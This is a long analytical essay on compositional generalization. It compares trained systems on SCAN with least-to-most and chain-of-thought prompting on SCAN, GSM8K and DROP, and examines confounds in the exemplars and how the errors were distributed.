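Chen and colleagues had a neural network operate a small machine instead of writing the actions itself. The machine's seven operations include reading the next word, setting a partial result aside on a stack, and joining stored sequences together. To translate "look twice", for example, the network has the machine produce LOOK and join it to itself. The network therefore handles only a small part of the command at a time.

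The network had to discover which operations to use for each command. During training, it went through the examples from short to long and searched for operations that gave the right output, favoring those that built the output from pieces. A further procedure grouped words that called for the same operations, such as "twice" and "thrice." The system scored 100% on every split in all five runs. Without the grouping, it still reached 100% on the length split in two runs but scored only about 20% in the other three, because it could misinterpret the missing pattern.

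Another approach is grammar induction, in which a program looks for a set of rules that explains the examples. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) began with one rule for each training example. Their algorithm then added more general rules whenever these made others unnecessary and shortened the description of the data. One rule it found was, in effect, "*x* thrice becomes *x x x*". The researchers supplied the preference for a short grammar and the form of the rules, which allowed at most two slots in each command pattern. A neural network learned to choose among the possible ways of applying the rules. The system solved SCAN with less tailoring than most, but on ordinary human questions it sometimes produced no answer and needed a language model as a fallback.

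Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network to write out a whole grammar from a sample of commands and actions. Training used about 9 million random grammars in a format similar to SCAN's, which the researchers had adjusted to make sure that SCAN's own grammar was among the possibilities. At test time the network proposed grammars until one reproduced all the examples it was given. It needed about 150 SCAN examples and 39 seconds, on average, to solve the length split. When it had to rely on its first proposal, it scored 0%.

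A perfect score on SCAN did not guarantee success on other tests. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) describes another system that scored 100% on SCAN, and reports that Chen and colleagues' stack machine scored about 0% on PCFG, a test of commands for rearranging lists. Shaw and colleagues found that SCAN scores were a poor guide to performance on questions written by people. This is one reason researchers moved on to broader tests such as CFQ and COGS.

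### A trained system from 2025

Ordinary transformers still struggle when given only modest help. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) automatically extracted templates with open slots from the training commands and used them to rewrite the data. Their transformer reached 47.8% on the "jump" split and 20.3% on "around right", which is much better than the same model did without templates but far from solving either split.

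*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRAGE, a system that gets much more help and scores 99.6% on SCAN as a whole and 99.4% on the length split. Its transformer has 1.19 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trains on random grammars but never on SCAN. It learns to take a list of rules and a command and find the innermost phrases that a rule can resolve. A separate component stores the results and replaces each phrase with a single symbol, and the transformer then repeats the step on the shortened command until nothing is left to resolve.

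For the SCAN test, the transformer receives the complete rules of the grammar, with a priority for each one. The priorities determine, for example, whether "around" comes before "thrice". A separate program can extract the rules from examples, but the rules have to be correct. When Noviello and colleagues removed the priorities, accuracy fell to 71.9%. When they added small random errors to the number of words each rule applies to, accuracy fell to 0.065%.

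An ordinary transformer trained on SCAN to write the whole action sequence at once scored 15.9% on the length split when given the same rules, compared with 13.6% without them. The rules were of little use to this network, which had not learned to apply them one step at a time.

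## Least-to-most prompting on SCAN

Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting on the test set of SCAN's length split, the 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions. They used a separate prompt for each stage. The decomposition prompt has 8 exemplars that split commands into shorter ones without giving any actions. The solving prompt has 14 exemplars that translate commands into actions and explain each translation. None of these translations is longer than 8 actions, so the model had to produce outputs at least three times as long as any it was shown.

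The chain-of-thought prompt contained only the 14 translation exemplars that least-to-most prompting also used. The standard prompt used the same exemplars without the explanations. In the last-letter experiment, by contrast, the chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts explained the three-word list differently. On SCAN, least-to-most prompting still differed from chain-of-thought prompting in several ways at once, because it added exemplars, made separate calls and reused earlier answers.

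### One command through both prompts

The command "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right" translates to 27 actions. In the decomposition call, code-davinci-002 split it into "jump left", "jump around left", "jump around left thrice" and "walk opposite right". This matches the exemplars, in which a phrase with "around" is listed after the same phrase without it, a repetition word adds one more command to the list, and a phrase with "opposite" is not split.

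The solving stage then took five calls. The answers below use the prompts' shorthand, in which a plus sign puts one action after another and a number repeats what comes before it. The prompts spell LTURN as TURN_LEFT and RTURN as TURN_RIGHT.

| Solving call | Command | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | jump left | `LTURN + JUMP` |
| 2 | jump around left | `(LTURN + JUMP) * 4` |
| 3 | jump around left thrice | `(LTURN + JUMP) * 4 * 3` |
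| 4 | walk opposite right | `RTURN * 2 + WALK` |
| 5 | The whole command | `(LTURN + JUMP) * 4 * 3 + RTURN * 2 + WALK` |

The first solving call contains only the 14 exemplars and "jump left". The fifth contains the exemplars, the four earlier commands with their answers, and the whole command. The model then only has to copy two of the earlier answers and join them. The earlier calls require just as little work. To answer "jump around left thrice", for example, the model copies its answer to "jump around left" and adds `* 3`.

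The longest commands have two phrases like "jump around left thrice", and they take one decomposition call and seven solving calls. In the printed runs, "turn left" has no separate call, even when the decomposition lists it.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model gets the 14 exemplars and the whole command in a single call. It has to follow the format of the exemplars, which is to name the parts of the command, give the output of each part, and join the outputs. Each exemplar breaks its command down by only one level. For example, the exemplar for "run and look twice" gives `RUN` for "run" and `LOOK * 2` for "look twice", then joins them, without working out "look twice" from "look".

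One level is enough for a short command, but for the 27-action command, the same format requires the model to give the output of "jump around left thrice" before it has written anything about "jump left" or "jump around left". In least-to-most prompting, the answers to those smaller commands are already in the prompt when the model needs them. The 14 exemplars therefore suit least-to-most prompting much better than chain-of-thought prompting, though both methods use them.

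### The shorthand

The shorthand comes from Python. In the prompts, "look twice" becomes `"LOOK" * 2` instead of LOOK LOOK. Zhou and colleagues adopted it to keep the prompts within the models' input limit, usually about 2,000 tokens. After the last call, a script expanded the expression into a plain list of actions.

All three prompting methods used the shorthand, so it does not explain the differences between them, but it does change what the length split measures. The networks of 2018 had to write up to 48 actions one at a time, and they could stop too early or lose their place. With the shorthand, even a 48-action answer is only two bracketed pairs of actions with a few numbers after them. The remaining difficulty is working out which actions each number applies to, which depends more on composition than on length.

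Zhou and colleagues anticipated the objection that the script was solving part of the task. They wrote another prompt, with six exemplars, that had code-davinci-002 expand the expressions itself. The model first merged adjacent multipliers, turning `* 4 * 2` into `* 8`, and then numbered each repetition as it wrote it out, which makes it easier to keep count. It correctly expanded 99.7% of a random sample of 1,000 expressions from the main experiment.

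This happens to equal the score for producing the expressions. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model would get about 99.4% of the commands right without the script (0.997 × 0.997). The script was therefore a convenience, since the model could also handle long outputs when given another prompt showing it how to count.

### Results on three models

The table gives the percentage of test commands for which the whole action sequence was correct. The figures for text-davinci-002 come from a random sample of 100 commands.

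| Prompting method | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Least-to-most | 99.7 | 76.0 | 60.7 |

Least-to-most prompting scores far higher than the other two methods with every model. Even with a margin of error of about eight points, its 76.0% with text-davinci-002 is far above any score from the other two methods.

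More surprisingly, chain-of-thought prompting did no better than standard prompting. With code-davinci-002, the two methods' scores differed by about 20 commands out of 3,920, which could easily be chance. Written steps had helped the same model a great deal on the last-letter task, so the low chain-of-thought score on SCAN may be due more to the particular steps used there than to written steps in general.

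*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on compositionality, attributes the rise from 16.7% to 99.7% to new prompting methods and names both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting. Crediting both is partly defensible because the solving exemplars contain written reasoning, but chain-of-thought prompting alone did not raise the score.

The oldest model, code-davinci-001, gained much more here than on the last-letter task. The individual steps in SCAN seem to be easier for it. If every test command took seven equally reliable steps, a score of 60.7% would mean that each step succeeded about 93% of the time, compared with about 58% for each join in the last-letter task. The same calculation gives about 99.95% per step for code-davinci-002. Many commands take fewer than seven steps, so the true rates are probably a little lower. Still, these estimates show why compounding errors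 reduced accuracy so little, since even the longest SCAN command is only a few steps deep.

### Why chain-of-thought prompting failed

Zhou and colleagues printed five chain-of-thought failures by code-davinci-002. Each one includes a phrase with "around" that the model got wrong.

| Command | Phrase | Correct output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| look around right and look around right thrice | look around right | `(RTURN + LOOK) * 4` | `RTURN * 4 + LOOK` |
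| run around left thrice and run left twice | run around left thrice | `(LTURN + RUN) * 4 * 3` | `(LTURN + RUN) * 3` |
| walk and walk around left thrice | walk around left thrice | `(LTURN + WALK) * 4 * 3` | `(LTURN + WALK) * 4` |
| jump around right thrice after turn opposite left twice | jump around right thrice | `(RTURN + JUMP) * 4 * 3` | `(RTURN + JUMP) * 4` |
| run opposite right after walk around right thrice | walk around right thrice | `(RTURN + WALK) * 4 * 3` | `(RTURN + WALK) * 3` |

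In all five cases, the model split the command correctly at "and" or "after" and put the two halves in the right order. It had learned the one level of decomposition that the exemplars show. It made its mistakes at the next level down, where it had to give the output for a whole phrase at once.

In the first failure, the model translated "look around right" as four turns followed by one look, instead of a turn and a look repeated four times. It may have mixed up two of its exemplars, one that translates "turn around right" as four turns and another that translates "walk opposite left" as two turns followed by a walk. The wrong answer has four turns, like the first, followed by a single action, like the second. With least-to-most prompting, the model first translates "look right" as `RTURN + LOOK`. It then only has to repeat that unit four times, so it is much less likely to group the actions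 wrongly.

In the other four failures, the model wrote only one of the two multipliers needed for a phrase like "walk around left thrice", which takes a 4 for "around" and a 3 for "thrice". Two of these answers also contained a similar mistake, such as translating "run left twice" as one turn and two runs.

Three of the five printed successes contain the pattern that is missing from the training part of the length split, a verb followed by "around left thrice" or "around right thrice". In one of them, the model went straight from "jump around right thrice" to `(RTURN + JUMP) * 12`, which is correct. So the model was not simply solving the 19.8% of test commands without that pattern and failing the rest, although its accuracy of 16.2% is not far from that share.

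The older model's errors offer a rough test of this explanation. When splitting one command, code-davinci-001 skipped a level, going directly from "run left" to "run around left twice". It then translated the longer phrase as `(LTURN + RUN) * 2`, losing the 4, just as code-davinci-002 did under chain-of-thought prompting. In another command it skipped the same level and still translated the phrase correctly. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that writing down the intermediate answer is what matters, because the error appeared even though the calls were separate.

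### The errors that remained

With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 failed on 13 of the 3,920 test commands. Zhou and colleagues classified all 13, along with 20 randomly chosen failures from each of the other two models. Some of the other models' failures contain more than one error.

| Error | code-davinci-002 (13 failures) | code-davinci-001 (20 failures) | text-davinci-002 (20 failures) |
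|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decomposition | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| "Twice" or "thrice" misapplied after "around" | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| "Twice" or "thrice" misapplied elsewhere | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| "After" treated as "and" | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| "Left" or "right" mistranslated | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Earlier answer copied wrongly | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The paper's text beside this table mixes up the model names and attributes the best results to text-davinci-002. The worked examples match the table, so code-davinci-002 made the 13 errors.

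All 13 of those errors came from the solving stage, not from decomposition. Splitting a SCAN command was evidently as easy for this model as splitting a list of words.

Six of the errors involve "twice" or "thrice" after "around". In the three examples that Zhou and colleagues describe, the model had correctly translated the "around" phrase with a multiplier of 4. When it applied "thrice", it should have written `* 4 * 3`, or 12, but it wrote a single 8 or 9. In the two cases with an 8, the printed outputs show that the model started again from "jump right" and tried to count how many times to repeat it. It failed because it did not take the correct translation of "jump around right", which was already in the prompt, and repeat that three times.

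In the other seven errors, the model translated both halves correctly but joined them in the wrong order, as if "after" meant "and". The paper gives five of these commands, and each has the same verb in both halves, as in "walk around left thrice after walk right twice". That would be unlikely if the verb made no difference, but Zhou and colleagues do not comment on it. The procedure may also contribute. The subproblems follow the order of the words in the command, so the two finished answers appear in the prompt in the right order for "and" but the wrong order for "after". Only one of the 14 solving exemplars contains "after".

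The other models made a wider range of errors. text-davinci-002 once invented an action, LOOK_LEFT, for "look left". More often, it replaced the 4 for "around" with the 3 for "thrice" when it should have kept both. code-davinci-002 made the same mistake under chain-of-thought prompting, so a weaker model can drop a multiplier even when the intermediate answer is already in the prompt.

### What the exemplars gave away

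The main comparison, 99.7% against 16.2%, does not isolate the effect of splitting a problem into separate calls, because only the least-to-most prompt included the 8 decomposition exemplars. These exemplars contain no actions, but they show how SCAN commands fit together, which is most of what the length split is supposed to test.

One of the eight splits "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". This order shows that "thrice" applies to the whole of "look around right", which the training part of the length split does not settle.

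The command also belongs to the test part of the split, because its output has 25 actions and the training part stops at 22. The other seven decomposition exemplars all have outputs of 10 actions or fewer. This is inferred from the printed prompts. Zhou and colleagues do not mention it, and they may well have chosen the command without checking its length.

The overlap hardly affects the score. It involves only two of the 3,920 test commands, this one and "look around right thrice", and the prompt does not give the actions for either. The command's structure matters more. It contains the pattern that Newman and colleagues found to be missing from the training set, and the prompt showed the model how to break it down. In this respect, the model had an easier test than the trained networks whose scores it beat.

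The model might have managed without this help, because a second exemplar shows that "jump right" comes before "jump around right", and two more show "thrice" applied last to a phrase with "opposite". An easy test would be to replace the exemplar with "look around right twice and walk", which has 17 actions and so falls within the training part. Zhou and colleagues did not report such a run.

*Route-and-Reason* (2025), a paper on dividing reasoning work among language models, reuses the eight exemplar commands, including the one with 25 actions, in a prompt for collecting SCAN decompositions. Any evaluation that uses this prompt on the length split will have the same overlap.

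A broader problem is that whoever wrote the prompts already knew SCAN's grammar and chose examples to convey it. Zhou and colleagues say they meant the 14 solving exemplars to cover the full meaning of SCAN commands, and all 13 words of the language appear in them. A network trained on SCAN gets far more examples, but it has to discover the rules itself. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up that extends least-to-most prompting to more natural language, explains that so few exemplars were enough because the grammar is small. SCAN has only 20 rules, so eight decomposition exemplars can cover it, but a person could not cover English this way.

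This objection also applies to chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same 14 exemplars and still failed. Coverage of the grammar therefore helps explain how a prompt could reach 99.7%, but not the gap between the two methods.

Memorization is also a poor explanation for the gap. The model may have already seen the test, since SCAN had been public for more than four years when code-davinci-002 appeared, and OpenAI had trained the model on a great deal of public code and text. In *The Curse of CoT*, a study of newer models, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that SCAN's commands and answers may have appeared to some extent in training data. Prior exposure could have made the language more familiar to code-davinci-002. But a model that had memorized the answers should not have failed five times out of six with the other two prompts, and the shorthand differs from the plain lists of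 actions in the dataset.

### The case for the result

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that their method needs only 14 exemplars and a general-purpose model with no further training. They contrast this with the specialized systems that had already solved SCAN, which learned from a full training set of more than 15,000 examples.

The method does have this practical advantage, since someone who understands the rules of a new command language can write a prompt in an afternoon without designing a network. But the numbers of examples are less comparable than they look. The figure of 14 leaves out the 8 decomposition exemplars, so the true total is 22. It also leaves out everything code-davinci-002 learned before it saw the prompt, including what a plus sign and a multiplier mean in Python. A network trained from scratch has to learn all of that from its training examples. Those examples number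 in the thousands and are unselected, whereas an expert wrote the 22 in the prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed the same on every other split of SCAN and on the dataset as a whole. This rules out the prompt working only on long commands. But it is weaker evidence of generalization than it would be for a trained network, because each split withholds something different from the network's training. A prompted model is not trained on the split's training set, so with a fixed prompt the split determines only which commands the model has to answer.

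The printed prompt even breaks the rules of one split. The training part of the "jump" split shows "jump" only on its own, but the solving prompt includes "jump left" and "jump right thrice", both with their actions. A language model would probably have managed "jump" without that help, since the prompt shows how the other verbs behave and the model has already learned that "jump" is a verb. But the score on that split still doesn't measure what Lake and Baroni designed the split to test.

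The method's generalization to longer outputs clearly counts in its favor. The solving exemplars have outputs of at most 8 actions, well below the 22 allowed in the training part of the length split, yet code-davinci-002 learned from them to translate commands with up to 48 actions almost without error. Even if the decomposition exemplars revealed the structure, the model had to carry out each translation itself, and no exemplar showed the actions for "thrice" applied to "around".

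### The missing single-pass prompt

The experiment lacks a chain-of-thought prompt that works through every level of a command. Its exemplars would do this in one output, in the order that least-to-most prompting uses. For "look around right twice and walk", an exemplar would first give the output of "look right", then repeat it four times for "look around right", double that for "twice", and add the output of "walk". This would show the model how commands fit together and have it reuse its earlier answers, but in only one call.

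Zhou and colleagues did not report a single-pass version for SCAN. If one scored close to 99.7%, the advantage on SCAN would come from what the exemplars show and from building on written answers. If it stayed near 16%, the advantage would come from the separate calls.

There is good reason to expect a high score from a single output. Each solving prompt contains all the earlier commands and answers, so the prompt for "jump around left thrice" includes the exemplars and the solved commands "jump left" and "jump around left". In a single output, the model would have almost the same text in its context at that point. The main difference is that it would have to write the next subproblem itself, whereas in the two-stage procedure a script supplies it from the list. A weaker model might skip a subproblem, as code-davinci-001 did when it made its lists. But code-davinci-002 made no decomposition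 errors in the test, so it would probably keep to the order. The last-letter results also support this expectation, since GPT-3.5-turbo did about as well building up the answer in one output as code-davinci-002 did with separate calls.

However, information about the rules is not always enough. The complete SCAN rules barely helped the ordinary transformer that Noviello and colleagues tested. But that network was small and had to write the whole action sequence at once, so its results are weak evidence of how code-davinci-002 would have done with a prompt that spelled out each step.

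No published run of this control on SCAN is easy to find. The closest design is in *Skills-in-Context* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023), whose prompts list the basic skills for a task and then show how to combine them, all within a single call. With this kind of prompt, text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, scored 98% on twelve-word lists in the last-letter task, compared with 80% with least-to-most prompting. This makes it more plausible that one detailed prompt could match the two-stage procedure on SCAN, although SCAN has several interacting rules and the last-letter task has only one.

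Zheng and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers on SCAN, using 1,000 commands and 16 newer models, but their exemplars showed only commands and actions, so the models had to decide which steps to write. Across four text-based tasks, including SCAN, direct answers were about 10% more accurate in relative terms. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the models' difficulty in stating the underlying rule correctly from examples. Their prompts gave the models less guidance than the 2022 chain-of-thought prompt did, while the missing control would give more. Still, their finding fits the 2022 result, in which written steps did not help until the model was shown which steps to take.

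## Math word problems and questions about numbers in a text

Each word problem needs a new plan, unlike a list of words or a SCAN command, and finding the plan may be most of the work. Zhou and colleagues tried least-to-most prompting on GSM8K and DROP, two large sets of human-written questions. The method helped much less on GSM8K than on SCAN, and with better exemplars it did not help overall.

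### The two datasets

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems, because language models that did well on many other tasks still failed at multi-step reasoning. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), paid workers wrote the problems, other workers solved them, and a problem entered the collection only if the two answers matched. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution finds that she sold 24 clips in May, then adds 48 to get a total of 72. Problems take two to eight such steps.

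*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests reading as well as arithmetic. Its 96,000 questions about short passages require a reader to find several facts and then add, count or sort them. Zhou and colleagues used only the questions with numerical answers and reported results separately for 1,862 questions about football games and 3,988 about other subjects.

### Listing the subquestions first

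For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues wrote two prompts with the same single exemplar, which takes two steps to solve.

| Part of the exemplar | Chain-of-thought prompt | Least-to-most prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do they have together? | The same |
| Plan | None | Two numbered subquestions: how many apples Anna has, and how many they have together |
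| Solution | 2 + 5 = 7, then 5 + 7 = 12 | The same two sums, numbered to match the subquestions |

The least-to-most prompt ended with "Let's break down this problem", and the model then wrote its subquestions and their answers in a single output. In a second call, it only stated the final answer. The comparison therefore does not test solving the subquestions in separate calls. Both prompts have the same number of exemplars, and both solutions build on the earlier result, 7, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of planning the subquestions in advance.

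The next table shows the results for code-davinci-002. Zhou and colleagues give only percentages, but just one set of whole numbers matches them and adds up to the 1,319 problems in the test set.

| Steps in the expected solution | Problems | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 76.68% | 74.53% |
| 3 | 370 | 67.29% | 68.91% |
| 4 | 298 | 59.39% | 59.73% |
| 5 or more | 325 | 39.07% | 45.23% |
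| All | 1,319 | 60.87% | 62.39% |

Least-to-most prompting solved 823 problems and chain-of-thought prompting solved 803. The whole difference comes from the problems with five or more steps, of which least-to-most prompting solved 147 and chain-of-thought prompting solved 127. Each method solved 676 of the other 994 problems.

That pattern only partly supports the idea that planning helps a model solve problems harder than its exemplars. The exemplar has two steps, so problems with three or four steps are already harder than anything in the prompt, yet planning added only seven correct answers on those 668 problems.

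Chance could also explain the overall gap. With 1,319 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and the gap is 1.5. But both methods answered the same problems, so a more sensitive check looks only at the problems that one method solved and the other did not. If there are *d* such problems, a lead of 20 is beyond what chance would usually produce (at the conventional 95% level) when

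20 / √*d* > 1.96, which means *d* < 104.

Zhou and colleagues do not report *d*. For the gain on the whole test set to be convincing, the two methods would have to agree on about 92% of problems, which is unlikely when each fails on nearly 40%. For the gain on long problems, they would have to agree on only about 68%, which is quite possible. The gain on long problems is therefore more believable, though still not certain.

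### What better exemplars added

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues describe a second comparison, using several exemplars they wrote from problems in GSM8K's training set. The least-to-most version used the full two-stage procedure, with seven exemplars for decomposition and four for solving. The chain-of-thought version used the same four problems as the solving stage.

| Prompt | Exemplars | Accuracy |
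|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, from Wei and colleagues | 8 | 61.18% |
| Chain-of-thought, apples | 1 | 60.87% |
| Least-to-most, apples | 1 | 62.39% |
| Chain-of-thought, carefully chosen | 4 | 68.61% |
| Least-to-most, carefully chosen | 7 + 4 | 68.01% |

Better exemplars raised the chain-of-thought score by 7.7 points, about five times the gain from the list of subquestions. They also removed the overall advantage of least-to-most prompting, which solved about eight fewer problems than chain-of-thought prompting. This is the most important GSM8K result for judging the method, because least-to-most prompting was tested with everything that is supposed to help it, including extra exemplars and a separate call for each subquestion.

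Zhou and colleagues explain that most test problems no longer needed more steps than the exemplars showed. One of the four solving problems, about an order of coffee and tea, takes six steps. Their explanation fits the idea that least-to-most prompting helps only with problems harder than the exemplars. But they do not break these scores down by number of steps, so the method could still have had a small advantage on the longest problems.

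A footnote shows that one faulty exemplar can change which method scores higher. In an earlier version of the paper, the last chain-of-thought exemplar asked how much change Sandy gets from $20, but gave the $17 cost of the drinks as the answer. With this mistake in the prompt, chain-of-thought prompting scored 62.77%, more than five points below least-to-most prompting. Adding the missing subtraction raised its score to 68.61%, above least-to-most prompting. The mistake may have come from the least-to-most prompt, where the corresponding exemplar asks only how much Sandy spent, so 17 is correct.

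The standard prompt contained the same wrong answer. Correcting it lowered accuracy from 18.65% to 17.06%, presumably by chance. That drop is about as large as the gain from listing subquestions in the one-exemplar comparison, which is another reason to give little weight to a difference that small.

### Exemplars with more steps

Fu, Peng and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found that exemplars with more reasoning steps make better prompts. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022), they built a chain-of-thought prompt from the eight GSM8K training problems whose solutions had the most steps. These solutions averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 in the prompt from Wei and colleagues and 2.8 in a random selection. The new prompt raised code-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 61.0% to 66.6%, while the random selection scored 60.4%. It also raised text-davinci-002's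 score from 48.1% to 55.4%.

A prompt with no list of subquestions did better than the one-exemplar least-to-most prompt on the same model. Fu and colleagues checked whether the longer solutions helped only because they put more text or more steps into the prompt. They used 200 problems held back from the training set. Eight exemplars with nine steps each scored 58.5%, while 24 exemplars with three steps each, also 72 steps in total, scored 51%. A prompt made from the longest exemplars had 50% more text but fewer steps, and it scored 57%. That is only three problems fewer than the nine-step prompt, so the test cannot separate the effect of steps from the effect of length very well. The 15-problem difference between the nine-step and three-step prompts is better evidence that long solutions teach something that many short ones do not.

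If long exemplars work by bringing hard problems within the range of the prompt, the gains should come mostly from hard problems. Fu and colleagues contradict themselves about which problems improved. Their text says that the gains were larger on problems with fewer steps, but the caption to the accompanying graph says that on GSM8K short exemplars were better for problems of up to three steps and long exemplars were better for the rest. The caption would support Zhou and colleagues' explanation, while the text would count against it.

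Small changes in wording also raised accuracy in the same validation tests. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised it by 5 points, and replacing "Q:" with "Question:" raised it by another 4. Each gain amounts to ten problems or fewer, so chance may account for part of it. Still, the phrase "Let's break down this problem" appeared only in Zhou and colleagues' least-to-most prompt, so their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the subquestions.

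### Questions about a passage

The gains on DROP were much larger and appeared with three models, one of which was a 540-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues do not name. The results for text-davinci-002 come from samples of 500 questions of each kind.

| Model | Questions | Standard | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Non-football | 58.78% | 74.77% | 82.45% |
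| code-davinci-002 | Football | 62.73% | 59.56% | 73.42% |
| text-davinci-002 | Non-football | 49.40% | 60.80% | 74.20% |
| text-davinci-002 | Football | 54.40% | 57.40% | 63.40% |
| 540-billion-parameter model | Non-football | 56.54% | 63.84% | 79.24% |
| 540-billion-parameter model | Football | 60.47% | 67.35% | 69.98% |

On non-football questions, least-to-most prompting beat chain-of-thought prompting by 8 to 15 points, far more than sampling error could explain. Its lead on football questions was less consistent, at almost 14 points with code-davinci-002 but only 2.6 with the largest model, which is close to the margin of error. Part of the 14-point lead comes from an unusually weak baseline, since code-davinci-002 was the only model that did worse on football questions with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting.

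One passage gives Buick's production as 37 automobiles in 1904 and 750 in 1905. The question is how many Buicks the company built "between 1904 and 1905". With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 found both numbers and subtracted them to get 713. With least-to-most prompting, it first answered how many Buicks the company built in 1904, then how many in 1905, and added the two answers to get the correct total, 787.

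The chain-of-thought prompt may have encouraged the subtraction, because all three of its exemplars end with one. The final questions in the three least-to-most solving exemplars also call for subtraction, so this alone cannot explain why one method added and the other didn't. The two subquestions may have made the yearly figures look like parts of a total, while the word "between" in the original question could suggest a difference.

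Zhou and colleagues give four other questions that only least-to-most prompting got right. Chain-of-thought prompting used a wrong fact in all four. For example, when asked how many more Mormons than Muslims there were, the model used the figure for Jewish adherents (25,000) instead of the one for Muslims (12,000). When asked how long after her marriage a woman had died, it calculated the time between her death and her husband's second wedding. A subquestion about a single fact gives the model less opportunity to use the wrong one.

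The least-to-most exemplars, however, also show the model how to look up facts. Most answers to their subquestions begin by quoting relevant words from the passage, whereas the chain-of-thought exemplars for non-football questions restate the facts after "According to the passage". Quoting could improve accuracy by itself, but correct answers do not always depend on it. In one of the printed examples that the model solved, it quoted the same irrelevant sentence for two subquestions and still gave the right year both times.

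The prompts differ in other ways too:

- For non-football questions, the chain-of-thought prompt has three exemplars, while least-to-most prompting has five for decomposition and three for solving. For football, the numbers are three against six and three.
- The non-football solving exemplars use different passages from the chain-of-thought exemplars, so even the three on each side do not match.
- One football exemplar asks how many points the Ravens had at halftime. The chain-of-thought version reads the score from the passage. The least-to-most version leaves the score out of the passage and adds up the points, explaining that a touchdown is worth 7 and a field goal 3. That rule is useful for other questions, and the chain-of-thought prompt never states it.

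DROP is therefore weaker evidence for decomposition than the size of the gains suggests. Zhou and colleagues did not report results for a single-output version like the one they used on GSM8K, or for a chain-of-thought prompt with eight or nine examples. Either would have shown how much of the gain came from the additional examples.

"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" attributes the large gains on DROP to most questions being trivial to split. Its review of 20 questions that least-to-most prompting got wrong fits this explanation. Only four had a bad decomposition, such as a single subquestion that merely rephrased the original. In 13, the model answered a subquestion wrongly, and in the other three the official answer was wrong.

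Those three are part of a wider problem with both datasets. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 250 DROP questions, discarded 41 as ambiguous or badly written, and corrected the answers to another six. They discarded 26 of 300 GSM8K problems and corrected one. One discarded problem mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later. Such flaws probably affect both prompting methods about equally, so they do not explain the gaps on DROP, but they limit how high any method can score.

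### Decompositions written by people

Zhou and colleagues also say that nearly every GSM8K problem on which least-to-most prompting failed could "eventually" be solved with a decomposition written by hand. If so, code-davinci-002 could already do the individual steps and lacked only a good decomposition. That would explain why the method helped so much on SCAN, where the decomposition is easy to find, and so little on GSM8K.

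The paper gives no figures for this claim. The one-exemplar prompt failed on 496 problems, but the paper does not report how many of these the researchers tried, how many attempts each one took, or whether the person writing the decomposition knew the correct answer. Someone who knows the answer and can keep rewriting the subquestions will often succeed by removing whatever the model got wrong.

Subquestions can also contain part of the solution, as one of Zhou and colleagues' exemplars shows. Pam is half as old as Rena, and in ten years Rena will be 5 years older than Pam. The task is to find Pam's age now, and the supplied subquestion is how much older Rena is than Pam now. Whoever wrote that subquestion had already noticed that the age difference never changes, so the ten years do not matter. This is the main insight the problem requires, and the remaining algebra is short. Zhou and colleagues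 agree that people who know how to split a problem into parts they can solve have in effect solved it.

An earlier experiment gave the model even more help. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (2022), Patel, Mishra and colleagues split 50 questions by hand from each of eight datasets, including DROP, and gave the parts to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-3 then correctly answered more than 60% of the questions it had originally got wrong. But for questions that needed arithmetic, the last part named the operation, and a calculator carried it out. For a DROP question about the total number of two kinds of ship in a fleet, the model had to find the numbers 10 and 75, and the final instruction was "summation". Splitting the Buick question this way would have prevented the mistake that chain-of-thought prompting made.

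Some math decompositions left the model with nothing to do. One problem asks for the length of a train that passes a pole in 6 seconds at 180 kilometers per hour. In the decomposition, the calculator first multiplies 180 by 0.2778 to convert the speed to meters per second, then multiplies the result by 6. Patel and colleagues copied both operations from a formula supplied with the dataset.

When GPT-3 wrote the decompositions, it often chose the wrong operation for the last part. A smaller model, RoBERTa, answered the resulting subquestions. On DROP, RoBERTa's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 22.8 to 3.8 out of 100, but on SVAMP, a set of short math problems, its score rose from 7.4 to 17.4. GPT-3 therefore had real difficulty decomposing the questions, and much of that difficulty was in choosing the operation.

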